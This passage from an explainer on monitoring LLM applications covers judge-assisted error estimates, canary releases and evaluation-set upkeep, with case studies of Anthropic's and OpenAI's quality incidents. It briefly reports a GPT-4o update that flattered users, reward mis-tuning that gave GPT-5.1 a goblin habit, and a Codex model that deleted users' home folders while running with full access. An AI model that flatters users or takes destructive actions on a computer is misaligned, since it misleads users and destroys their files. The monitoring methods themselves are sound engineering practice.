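estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate − average of (judge's grade − human grade) on the sample

In the earlier example, half of the shop's traffic was about new topics. The true pass rate was 70% and the judge's was 75%, and correcting the judge's rate with the error rates measured in spring gave 79%. Now suppose people grade 200 random answers from the current month. They pass 140, while the judge passes 150 of the same answers, so its pass rate is five points too high. The corrected estimate is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, which matches the true rate. The team does not need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because the new labels measure its bias on current traffic.

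A judge like this one improves precision modestly. With 200 human labels alone, the margin of error is 6.4 points. Adding the judge at full weight reduces it to 6.0, and adding it at the best weight, 0.56, reduces it to 5.4. These figures assume the judge grades enough traffic for its own sampling error to be negligible.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the best weight from the previous 60 steps. The weight can't depend on the current step's data, because that could bias the estimate. They then average the corrected estimates over time, compute a lower bound that is valid at all times, and apply the same alarm rule as before.

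The correction also widens the range of possible values. A pass-or-fail error is always 0 or 1, but a corrected estimate for a single step can fall anywhere between −*w* and 1 + *w*. This loosens the bound, so the model speeds up detection only if it reduces the noise enough to offset the wider range.

### The experiment with harder prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions from public benchmarks, including medical exams and tests of common sense. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The benchmarks' answer keys replaced human graders. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder prompts, which a larger model had also answered wrongly.

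The true running error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised the alarm at about step 500 on average, while a monitor that used only the labelled answers raised it at about step 530. Prediction-powered monitoring therefore cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%.

A better labelling model helped more:

| Labelling model | Average alarm, weight fixed at 1 | Average alarm, weight adjusted |
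|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the delay was 170 steps, about a third shorter than with labels alone. Today's models are much stronger, so they may well shorten the delay further, at least on questions with clear answers.

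In runs without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. That target is still high for a team whose engineers have to investigate each alarm. The researchers' default settings allow a higher rate, with 20% for the live bound and 5% for the baseline. In their approximation for a simpler case, where the error rate is too high from the start, the delay is proportional to log(1/α), where α is the allowance for the live bound. Cutting α from 20% to 4% would therefore double the delay.

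In another language-model test, which was closer to the shop's problem, a medical model received medical questions and then a growing share of questions from another field. Prediction-powered monitoring again raised the alarm earlier than monitoring with labels alone. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed its limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with model-made labels and step 800 without them. A method that used no true labels after deployment raised no alarm during the test, which is a good reason to collect at least a few.

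### When the labelled sample is not random

The guarantee on false alarms requires correct human labels, with at least one at every step. It holds regardless of the judge's accuracy or how the traffic changes. If labels arrive only at some steps, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a label-free method in between, but that method relies on an assumption about its own errors that is hard to check.

Teams are most likely to violate the assumption that people grade a random sample of the same traffic. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that conversations are often selected for human grading because they drew a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. They tested the effect on a dataset in which users had rated every answer, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which rejected answers were about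 twice as likely to appear as others. The resulting bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered estimates have the same problem, because the judge's errors on the sample no longer represent its errors on all traffic.

Suppose the shop's bad answers are twice as likely as its good ones to reach a human grader. The true pass rate is still 70%, but people pass only 54% of the answers they see. As before, the judge passes 40% of all bad answers, so it passes 67% of this sample. The correction is now 13 points instead of 5, and the estimate is 62%, so using the judge removes only about half of the bias.

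Here the bias exaggerates the problem and could cause a false alarm. As with approval ratings, a change in how readily customers complain could also hide a real decline.

The team can randomly sample some answers at a higher rate than others, as long as it knows each answer's chance of being picked. The shop could grade answers to subscription questions at four times the usual rate and give each one a quarter of the usual weight in the overall average. The team should leave flagged conversations out of this average unless it can correct for how they were chosen.

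Slices are harder to monitor because each gets so few labels. If the shop spreads 200 labels evenly over 20 slices, a slice with a pass rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 28 points. Kawano and colleagues reduce this noise by pulling each slice's estimate toward a pattern shared by all the slices:

weight on the slice's own estimate = variance between slices / (variance between slices + sampling variance)

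If true pass rates typically differ by ten points between slices, the weight is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.021), or about 0.32. A slice that scores 40% when the average is 70% would get an estimate of about 60%. On a benchmark and on conversations that users had graded, this approach gave more accurate estimates than treating each domain separately. But if the 40% is real, because the shop has just launched something the assistant can't handle, smoothing will make the failure look much milder. An unusually low raw score is therefore a good reason to collect more labels from that slice.

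### Shadow runs, canary releases and A/B tests

When the team changes the application, it can compare the old and new versions directly. In a shadow run, the team sends a copy of live queries to the new version and logs its answers, while users see only the old version's answers. This exposes crashes, slow responses and badly formatted output before they affect users. Graders can also compare both versions' answers to the same live query, so differences in the mix of queries don't add noise.

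A shadow run can't show how users would react to the new version. The comparison also becomes less fair after the first answer, because the user's next message responds to what the old version wrote. If only the old version asked for an order number, the new one will still receive it. The shadow version also must not repeat actions such as issuing a refund, so the team has to simulate the refund tool and may miss failures in the real one.

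A canary release shows the new version's answers to some users. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process from the software company FlowX.AI. Candidate fixes first run on stored cases with known answers, and a candidate proceeds only if it is significantly better than the current version. The winner then receives a small share of live traffic, for instance 10%, and the system automatically rolls it back if its scores get worse. The paper's worked example uses illustrative figures, so it doesn't show how often a fix passes the first stage and fails the second.

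Repeated testing is also a problem at the stored-case stage. If ten useless fixes each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. Similarly, a canary that applies an ordinary test every hour and rolls back at the first bad result will reject many good versions.

A small canary takes a long time to detect a moderate decline in quality. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and the new version lowers the pass rate from 88% to 83%. The team needs about 360 graded canary conversations for an 80% chance of detecting this with a single test at the 5% significance level. If the canary receives 1% of traffic, collecting them takes almost four days. Even then, the team can miss rare failures. If customers report a stolen card in one conversation in 1,000 and the new version mishandles all of these conversations, there is a 70% chance that none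 of them is among the 360.

An A/B test uses more traffic for longer, so it can detect smaller differences and outcomes that take longer to appear, such as whether customers contact the shop again within a week. It still misses harm that its measures don't cover, as it did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

Shadow runs and canary releases, like A/B tests, miss declines that affect both versions equally. The team can partly fix this by tracking the old version's score as well as the difference between the two versions' scores.

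According to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026), the monitoring company Datadog has added a feature that compares versions of an agent on live traffic, so teams don't have to rely only on stored evaluation sets.

### Fixed tests for changes in a provider's model

When a provider changes its model without notice, the team may have no old version to compare with the new one. The team can guard against this by running the same stored tests regularly. If nothing else has changed, a drop in scores larger than the usual noise suggests that the provider changed the model.

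*Test Before You Deploy* proposes grouping these tests by risk and setting a separate limit for each group. A coding assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON (a standard data format) every time and generate no security violations. If a group misses its limit, the team reviews the change before adopting it. If the provider has already replaced the model, the team can only adapt its prompts or switch to a fallback.

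In a small trial, the researchers ran 25 programming prompts three to five times on each of several Claude models. The results for database and login code were stable, while JSON tasks varied more between models. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers see this as a sign of a silent change. It could also be ordinary variation, because they found that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. A model that passes such a test 80% of the time would pass one day and fail the next 16% of the time.

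Strict limits don't suit such variable output. If a model produces valid JSON 99% of the time, a test of 100 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one failure, so a rule that requires a perfect score would usually block a model that hasn't changed. The researchers chose their limits by intuition and leave open how to set them properly. One option is to apply sequential monitoring to the test results as well.

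### What production monitors measure

Most monitoring relies on indirect measures. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found heavy use of distribution distances, LLM judge scores, response times and error rates, because correct labels arrive late or never. Fifteen sources reported missing labels as a problem, but only eight offered a way to address it, typically with substitute measures. The reviewers found little evidence on how well those substitutes match real quality, and they warn that the reliability of LLM judges in changing production conditions remains weakly tested.

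Shifts in a model's inputs were among the properties that sources monitored most often, but only two sources monitored concept drift. This fits the difference in effort, since software can compare two sets of queries on its own, but a person has to notice that the right answer to a query has changed. More teams would probably catch concept drift than this count suggests, because checking answers against current labels reveals the resulting errors even if nobody calls them concept drift. In the shop's case, a grader who knows about the 14-day refund window will fail an answer that promises 30 days.

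False alarms are also a common complaint in the review. Practitioners described alerts that were wrong or badly prioritised because the team had chosen unsuitable measures or thresholds. Making monitors more sensitive often added investigation work without improving the response. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking indirect measures against later labels or expert reviews, using both cases the monitor flagged and cases it didn't. Only the unflagged cases can show which failures the monitor misses.

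## Two incidents in which user reports ran ahead of the evaluations

In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic had to explain a fall in quality that users noticed before its evaluations detected it. Both times the cause was a change in the company's own system, not query shift. But for weeks its engineers couldn't be sure of that, because complaints can also rise when people ask harder questions or when a few unhappy users attract attention online. Anthropic had benchmarks, canary releases, staff who used the product and several ways for users to complain, so the incidents are a good test of a working feedback loop.

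### August and September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first decline to the systems that run its models. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests.

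A user who reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message, so some users had many misrouted messages in a row. About 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code had at least one. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Users could therefore disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

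Two more bugs appeared in late August. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, which caused Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next token exposed an old fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. The fault could remove the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

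Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month because the first reports looked like normal variation. The software developer Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, so there was some reason for doubt. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic still didn't immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that seemed ordinary.

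### Why the checks missed the bugs

If a bug affects 0.8% of requests and each test uses one request, the expected benchmark score can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, or fewer than two cases in a set of 200. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so some affected runs may have passed anyway.

Canary releases have the same difficulty. The shop needed about 360 graded conversations to detect a five-point fall, and a 0.8% fault would affect about three of them. A canary release also tests a change when it is new, but the routing error was more than three weeks old when it grew twentyfold, after engineers had changed something else.

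Rerunning logged queries could have misled the engineers here, although it usually helps to identify a change in the system. For most of August, a new Sonnet 4 request had about a 99% chance of reaching the right server, so an engineer who tried a user's prompt would probably have received a good answer. The compiler fault was just as hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests the chip processed together, which operations ran before or after it, and whether debugging tools were on.

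Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they often kept engineers from examining the failures they needed to reproduce.

Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, quality evaluations that run continuously on the production servers, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty token-selection method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

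### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The promised checks mainly targeted the servers, but the next problems arose in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to that software that caused problems in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who called the models directly through the API were not affected.

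On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company had judged the loss in quality acceptable.

Many users disagreed, but most people stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. People often leave defaults alone, so a team that treated staying on medium as implicit feedback could have wrongly concluded that users liked the new default. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April after more complaints.

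On 26 March, a second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, engineers meant to clear that reasoning once if the session had been idle for over an hour, but the code cleared it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

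The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Even without those experiments, an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the bug, since few test runs include an hour's pause. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before the user's message. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After complaints, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

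A drop of that size is hard to detect with a small test set. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, a team that tests the two prompts on separate samples needs about 2,900 cases per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. Running both prompts on the same cases reduces this to about 870 cases if the result changes on one case in ten, which is still far more than the 50 to 200 that Commey recommends. Anthropic gives no margin of error for its 3%, and the figure comes from one of several evaluations, so the true effect on users could have been smaller or larger.

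InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the missed faults partly to staff using different builds from the public. Anthropic has promised that more employees will use the exact public version. It will also run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and add a waiting period and a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality.

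### Delays and users' criticism

The time from each change to its fix varied from four days to almost five weeks.

| Change | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty token selection | 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 17 |
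| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The dates for the 2025 bugs are when Anthropic first deployed a fix or began to undo the change, and some platforms waited longer. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had resolved the problem with Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it found that the same problem affected Opus 3. Anthropic knew about the trade-off of the lower default effort from the start, so that delay, the longest in the table, wasn't a failure of detection.

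Users objected to the company's response as well as to the faults. Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

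Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality because it was short of computing power. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose. The suspicion is understandable, though, because Anthropic knew the lower effort setting would reduce quality somewhat, and the setting also used fewer tokens.

Kennedy's team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% is the effect of one prompt instruction on one evaluation, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But the 47% is hard to interpret without details of how the team measured it.

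The most detailed public complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She reported that Claude used to read several files before making a change but had begun editing sooner, and that it needed more help from the user (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). This evidence is useful because a program can count file reads and edits without any ratings. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning.

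InfoQ says the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later found, but the dates fit less well. Laurenzo's analysis places the shift between late February and early March, so it began before the default effort changed, and the other two changes came weeks later. The users were right that something was wrong, but their evidence didn't identify all the causes.

### How a small fault disappears in the average

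A calculation with invented figures shows why the first bug was so hard to see in user feedback. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 0.5% of normal answers and 5% of affected ones. If the bug affects 0.8% of answers, the overall thumbs-down rate becomes:

0.992 × 0.5% + 0.008 × 5% = 0.536%

The rate rises from 0.50% to about 0.54%, although affected users are ten times as likely to complain. To compare two periods of equal size, a team needs roughly this many answers in each:

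n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the thumbs-down rates before and after the change. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change. With rates of 0.005 and 0.00536, n is about 620,000. If the team could compare the affected answers alone with normal ones, it would need only about 200 of each. It would expect one thumbs-down among the normal answers and ten among the affected ones.

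| Answers compared | Share affected | Thumbs-down rate with the bug | Answers needed in the group | Total traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.8% | 0.54% | 620,000 | 620,000 |
| A slice that includes every affected answer | 10% | 0.95% | 5,600 | 70,000 |
| Affected answers only | 100% | 5% | 200 | 25,000 |
| All answers in the worst hour | 16% | 1.22% | 2,600 | 2,600 |

Even with a rough slice, in which only one answer in ten is affected, the team needs about a ninth of the traffic it would need without slicing. The last row also shows why the problem became much more obvious at the end of August, when the bug affected so many requests that the overall rate would have moved noticeably.

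The shop, with 10,000 conversations a day and one answer in each, would need 62 days of traffic before the bug and another 62 after it to detect the change in its overall rate. But Anthropic serves millions of users and could probably collect 620,000 answers quickly, so sample size alone doesn't explain its delay. The formula accounts only for random noise, not for changes in users and their questions. If such changes often move the thumbs-down rate by 0.04 points from week to week, a larger sample will measure the rise more precisely but won't show what caused it.

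Comparing slices within the same week removes much of this variation. If similar requests reach different servers roughly at random, the comparison is nearly as fair as an A/B test. Slices based on language or topic are less reliable because their users and questions differ in other ways.

### Similar reports from OpenAI

OpenAI had a comparable problem with its coding agent Codex in autumn 2025. Users increasingly complained about the agent's performance, but the team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or its main product measures. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a full-time investigation found several smaller problems and changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

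When a Codex session nearly fills the context window, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. This happened in a growing share of sessions, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Users were also connecting more external tools. These changes in use resemble query shift more than anything in Anthropic's two incidents does, although OpenAI's own features had encouraged some of them. The number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so a monitor that tracked only session length would probably have missed these changes.

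The team found one problem by training models to predict hourly user retention from properties of the requests, including software version, time of day, server cluster and hardware. The models' results gave some support to tests in which older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed that hardware. The team also changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that handled it.

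Another bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. With the invented thumbs-down rates used above, detecting a fault in 0.25% of answers from the overall rate would take about 6.2 million answers per period. Reading the reports is much quicker here, because an English answer that turns into Korean is easy to recognise.

A stranger case began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how an investigation into the model's verbal habits found a growing number of references to goblins and similar creatures. The company traced these to rewards for creature metaphors in the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Particle News' *OpenAI blames mis-tuned rewards for GPT goblin habit* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of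 replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of the traffic. Slicing by personality worked well here because the system recorded that setting and a program could count the word, but someone had to notice the references before anyone could know to count them.

OpenAI acknowledged another decline in Codex in May 2026. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the company fixed two issues after about 48 hours of worse performance. OpenAI published no postmortem, so outsiders can't tell what the issues were or how engineers found them.

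### Choosing a slice before anyone knows the fault

Server type is one slice worth monitoring from the start, since it mattered in Anthropic's routing error, in the Codex investigation, and in February 2024, when OpenAI traced nonsensical answers to certain configurations of graphics chips. Software version, model and user settings are sensible choices too. None of these requires engineers to read a conversation, so a team can often compare them even under strict privacy rules.

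Testing many slices produces more false alarms, just as daily testing does. With 1,000 slices, a team can keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by testing each slice at the 0.005% level. For a slice made up entirely of affected answers, this raises the number of answers needed only from about 200 to about 620.

Including the right slice among the thousand is much harder. In Anthropic's routing error, short requests and long-context servers were each normal, and the bad slice was short requests on long-context servers. A team that had thought to check this combination wouldn't have needed users' ratings, because finding any short requests on those servers would have revealed the error.

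Engineers can sometimes tell from a planned change which slice of sessions to check. Anthropic's engineers wrote special code for sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so they could have compared those sessions before and after the release. This approach doesn't help with side effects that nobody expects, such as a load-balancing change that makes an older routing error worse. Slicing by user or session also wouldn't have isolated the effect of the length limit, because the limit applied throughout Claude Code.

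Teams can prepare for unexpected faults by recording many properties of each request, including the server, the software version, the settings and the time since the previous message. They can define a slice after the first reports arrive. This still depends on someone reporting the fault, and users of automated workflows may not notice a bad result until several tasks later.

Some failures are too rare for a team to detect by tracking any rate. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This most often happened when Codex had full access to the computer without its usual protections, and the model tried to use the setting that identifies the user's home folder to define a temporary one. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A team might well monitor sessions with full access, but it would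 be unlikely to think of the rest of that combination before a user reported losing files.

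## Keeping the evaluation set current

No evaluation set will cover a failure nobody has imagined, such as deleting a user's home folder. A team can still keep its set close to what users ask, and the easiest way to start requires no new test queries.

### Reweighting the old queries

The team sorts the evaluation set and a recent sample of live traffic into the same query types. It then gives each test query a weight and averages the scores using these weights:

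weight = share of the query's type in live traffic / share of that type in the evaluation set

Suppose the shop's set has 80 lookups and 20 multi-step tasks, while live traffic is now half and half. Each lookup gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, and each multi-step task gets 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5. With the usual quality of 0.95 and 0.60, the score is:

(80 × 0.625 × 0.95 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.775

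This matches live quality, whereas the unweighted score is still 0.88. The price is precision, which statisticians express as an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64

The reweighted score is therefore about as precise as a score from 64 equally weighted queries. This estimate is slightly too optimistic because the formula assumes that every query is equally noisy, but half of the score now depends on 20 multi-step tasks, whose results vary more than those of lookups. The margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 7 for 100 queries split evenly between lookups and multi-step tasks. If the set had only five multi-step tasks, its effective size would be 19, and the team would do better to collect more of them.

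Reweighting can't correct for a query type that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose live traffic is 50% lookups, 30% multi-step tasks and 20% subscription questions, and the set has no subscription questions. Their weight would be 0.20 divided by zero. A program that skips them and rescales the other weights reports 0.82, which assumes that the assistant handles subscription questions as well as it handles the other queries on average. The team knows only that live quality lies between 0.655, if every subscription answer is bad, and 0.855, if every one is good.

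The method also assumes that the stored queries of each type resemble the live ones. Old multi-step tasks in English don't represent new ones in Portuguese. Cases from failures the team has since fixed will pass more often than live queries of the same type.

### Random audits

To fill these gaps, the team needs recent conversations with reliable grades. It can get them from a random audit, in which people grade every answer in a small random sample of all live traffic, whether or not anyone complained. The team can use the grades to estimate live quality and find where the LLM judge is wrong, and it can turn some of the conversations into test cases. If grading takes three minutes per conversation, 200 conversations a month take ten hours.

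A sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one example of a query type that makes up 2% of traffic. For a type that makes up 0.2%, the chance is only 33%. Rare but serious requests therefore need a separate draw. Suppose the shop has 300,000 conversations a month, and 300 of them report a stolen card. The team grades 50 of these, of which 30 pass, and 150 of the others, of which 132 pass. It weights each group by its share of traffic:

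0.001 × 30/50 + 0.999 × 132/150 = 0.88

The unweighted pass rate of the 200 graded conversations is 0.81, which understates overall quality because stolen-card reports are overrepresented, at a quarter of the sample. Sampling these reports separately slightly widens the margin of error for overall quality, from 4.5 points to 5.2, but the shop learns that about two in five of them go wrong.

The weak point is that the team has to find the stolen-card reports before it can sample them. If it uses a classifier that misses unusually worded reports, the estimate for stolen cards leaves out those reports, which the assistant may also be most likely to get wrong.

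The hamel.dev guide also lists ways to find failures faster, such as grouping similar conversations and reading a few from each group, or looking at extremes like very slow answers. These methods are not meant for estimating overall quality. The guide advises people to annotate at least 30 conversations themselves before an AI agent suggests others, because early suggestions can bias what they notice. It then advises them to continue, usually past 100, until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure.

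### Rotating cases around a fixed core

If the team adds cases from every audit and removes none, the set becomes slow to run and old cases still make up most of it. The team can instead rotate cases, retiring some as it adds others and keeping a fixed core for continuity. The shop might keep 60 of its 200 cases as the core, covering requests it must get right, such as those about stolen cards. Each quarter, it could replace the oldest of the other 140 with cases from recent audits.

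Commey recommends recording whether each case came from a production sample, a failure or a synthetic query. It also helps to record which policy document each reference answer depends on. If the refund window changes from 30 days to 14, for example, the team can find the affected cases and correct them before they block a good release.

A set that is good for finding faults may be a poor measure of live quality, so it matters where each case came from. The hamel.dev guide suggests a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful than 100%, because a set the application always passes isn't testing it enough. The team that runs Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, retires a task once every size of model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Retiring these tasks keeps the benchmark useful for comparing models, but it lowers the score. If the shop's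 assistant passes 164 of 200 cases and its team retires 50 that always pass, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.76, although the assistant hasn't changed.

The evaluation set is then harder than live traffic. A team that wants both a hard test and an estimate of live quality can compute the estimate using only the recent cases it drew at random.

Running a large set after every change can also be slow. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose benchmark of 519 questions takes about three hours per run. They used 287 past runs to estimate the difficulty of each question, sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of about equal size and kept the middle question from each. On 287 later runs, the score on this subset differed from the full score by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 for 200 random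 questions.

An adaptive method that chose each question based on the results so far had an error of only 1.0 point. Meta still deployed the fixed subsets because they are simpler and let engineers compare the same questions from run to run. A third method reused old results for questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed. It did worse than random sampling, with an error of 1.5 points even when it ran 69% of the questions. It can also hide a regression, because it doesn't rerun questions that used to pass reliably.

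Such a subset predicts the score on the full benchmark, not live quality. Meta's analysts wrote the questions, and if users now ask about something else, both scores are equally out of date. She and Lin didn't measure how often a subset would miss a regression. They recommend recalibrating the subset after material changes to the agent and periodically running the full benchmark to check it.

### Linking scores across versions

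Suppose the shop's current assistant scores 0.82 on the old set. The team refreshes the set, and the next version scores 0.78 on the new one. The 0.04 drop could come from the change in questions, so to compare the versions, the team also has to run the old version on the new set.

| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| New version | not run | 0.78 |

The new version scores 0.04 better than the old one on the same questions. The old version scores 0.08 worse on the new set than on the old set, which hid the gain. The comparison takes one extra run, but the team has to do it while the old version still works, and that may not be for long if the provider is about to retire the model.

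The gain could still be due to chance. Suppose the new set has 200 cases, and the new version passes 14 that the old one failed but fails 6 that the old one passed. That is a gain of 4 points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Commey's rough guide is 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference. This is about right at a pass rate of 90%, but at 80%, separate samples would need roughly 1,000 cases each. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed.

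A team can add up the gains from successive refreshes to get a long-term record, but the errors accumulate too. After four refreshes like this one, the margin of error would be almost nine points. Each gain also applies only to the mix of queries the team measured it on. The new version might do worse than the old one on the old set, and the team would have to fill in the table's empty cell to find out.

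If the old version of the application no longer runs, the team can compare its stored results on the fixed core of the evaluation set with the new version's results on the same cases. This comparison is less informative because the core contains none of the new kinds of query.

Version numbers can show which old scores are still comparable. When the Terminal-Bench team changes the tasks or the agent's environment, it raises the first number, and everyone has to run their agents again. A change in the second number means that only the grading changed, so people can regrade stored outputs. If only the third number changes, old results remain valid. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so it required new runs.

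### CursorBench

Cursor builds its evaluation set, CursorBench, from its own engineers' real sessions and refreshes it every few months. As Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, a tool traces committed code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a real query and a solution that a developer accepted.

The resulting tasks differ from those in public benchmarks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. The requests are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in those benchmarks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task consisting of an error trace and the word "fix".

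Cursor's changelog shows how the evaluation set has changed along with developers' work. Version 3.0 covered edits, refactoring and bug fixes. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and codebase understanding, and 3.2 added instruction following and advanced tool use. Version 4.0 introduced long tasks such as investigations and managing running jobs.

Scores changed sharply between versions. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* gives Composer 2.5 a score of 63.2% on version 3.1, while Cursor lists it at 27.7% on version 4.0. Anyone who missed the version numbers would think the model had become much worse. Subtracting the same 35.5 points from every old score wouldn't correct for the change, because a model that scored 30% would end up below zero. Evaluators have to run each model again on the new tasks, which can be expensive. The top entry, Opus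 5.5 at maximum effort, costs an average of $13.43 per task.

Building the evaluation set from committed code excludes requests where the agent failed and the developer gave up, and questions that never led to any code. Cursor tests some of these cases separately, such as whether an agent avoids editing code when the developer only asked a question. Its engineers may also ask for different things than its customers do.

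Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match online measures of developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do, but gives no correlation. The comparison also doesn't show that refreshing the set helped, because it doesn't include older versions of CursorBench. Cursor still runs experiments on live traffic, which catch cases where the grader marks an answer correct but it feels worse to the developer.

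### Whether recent queries predict live results better

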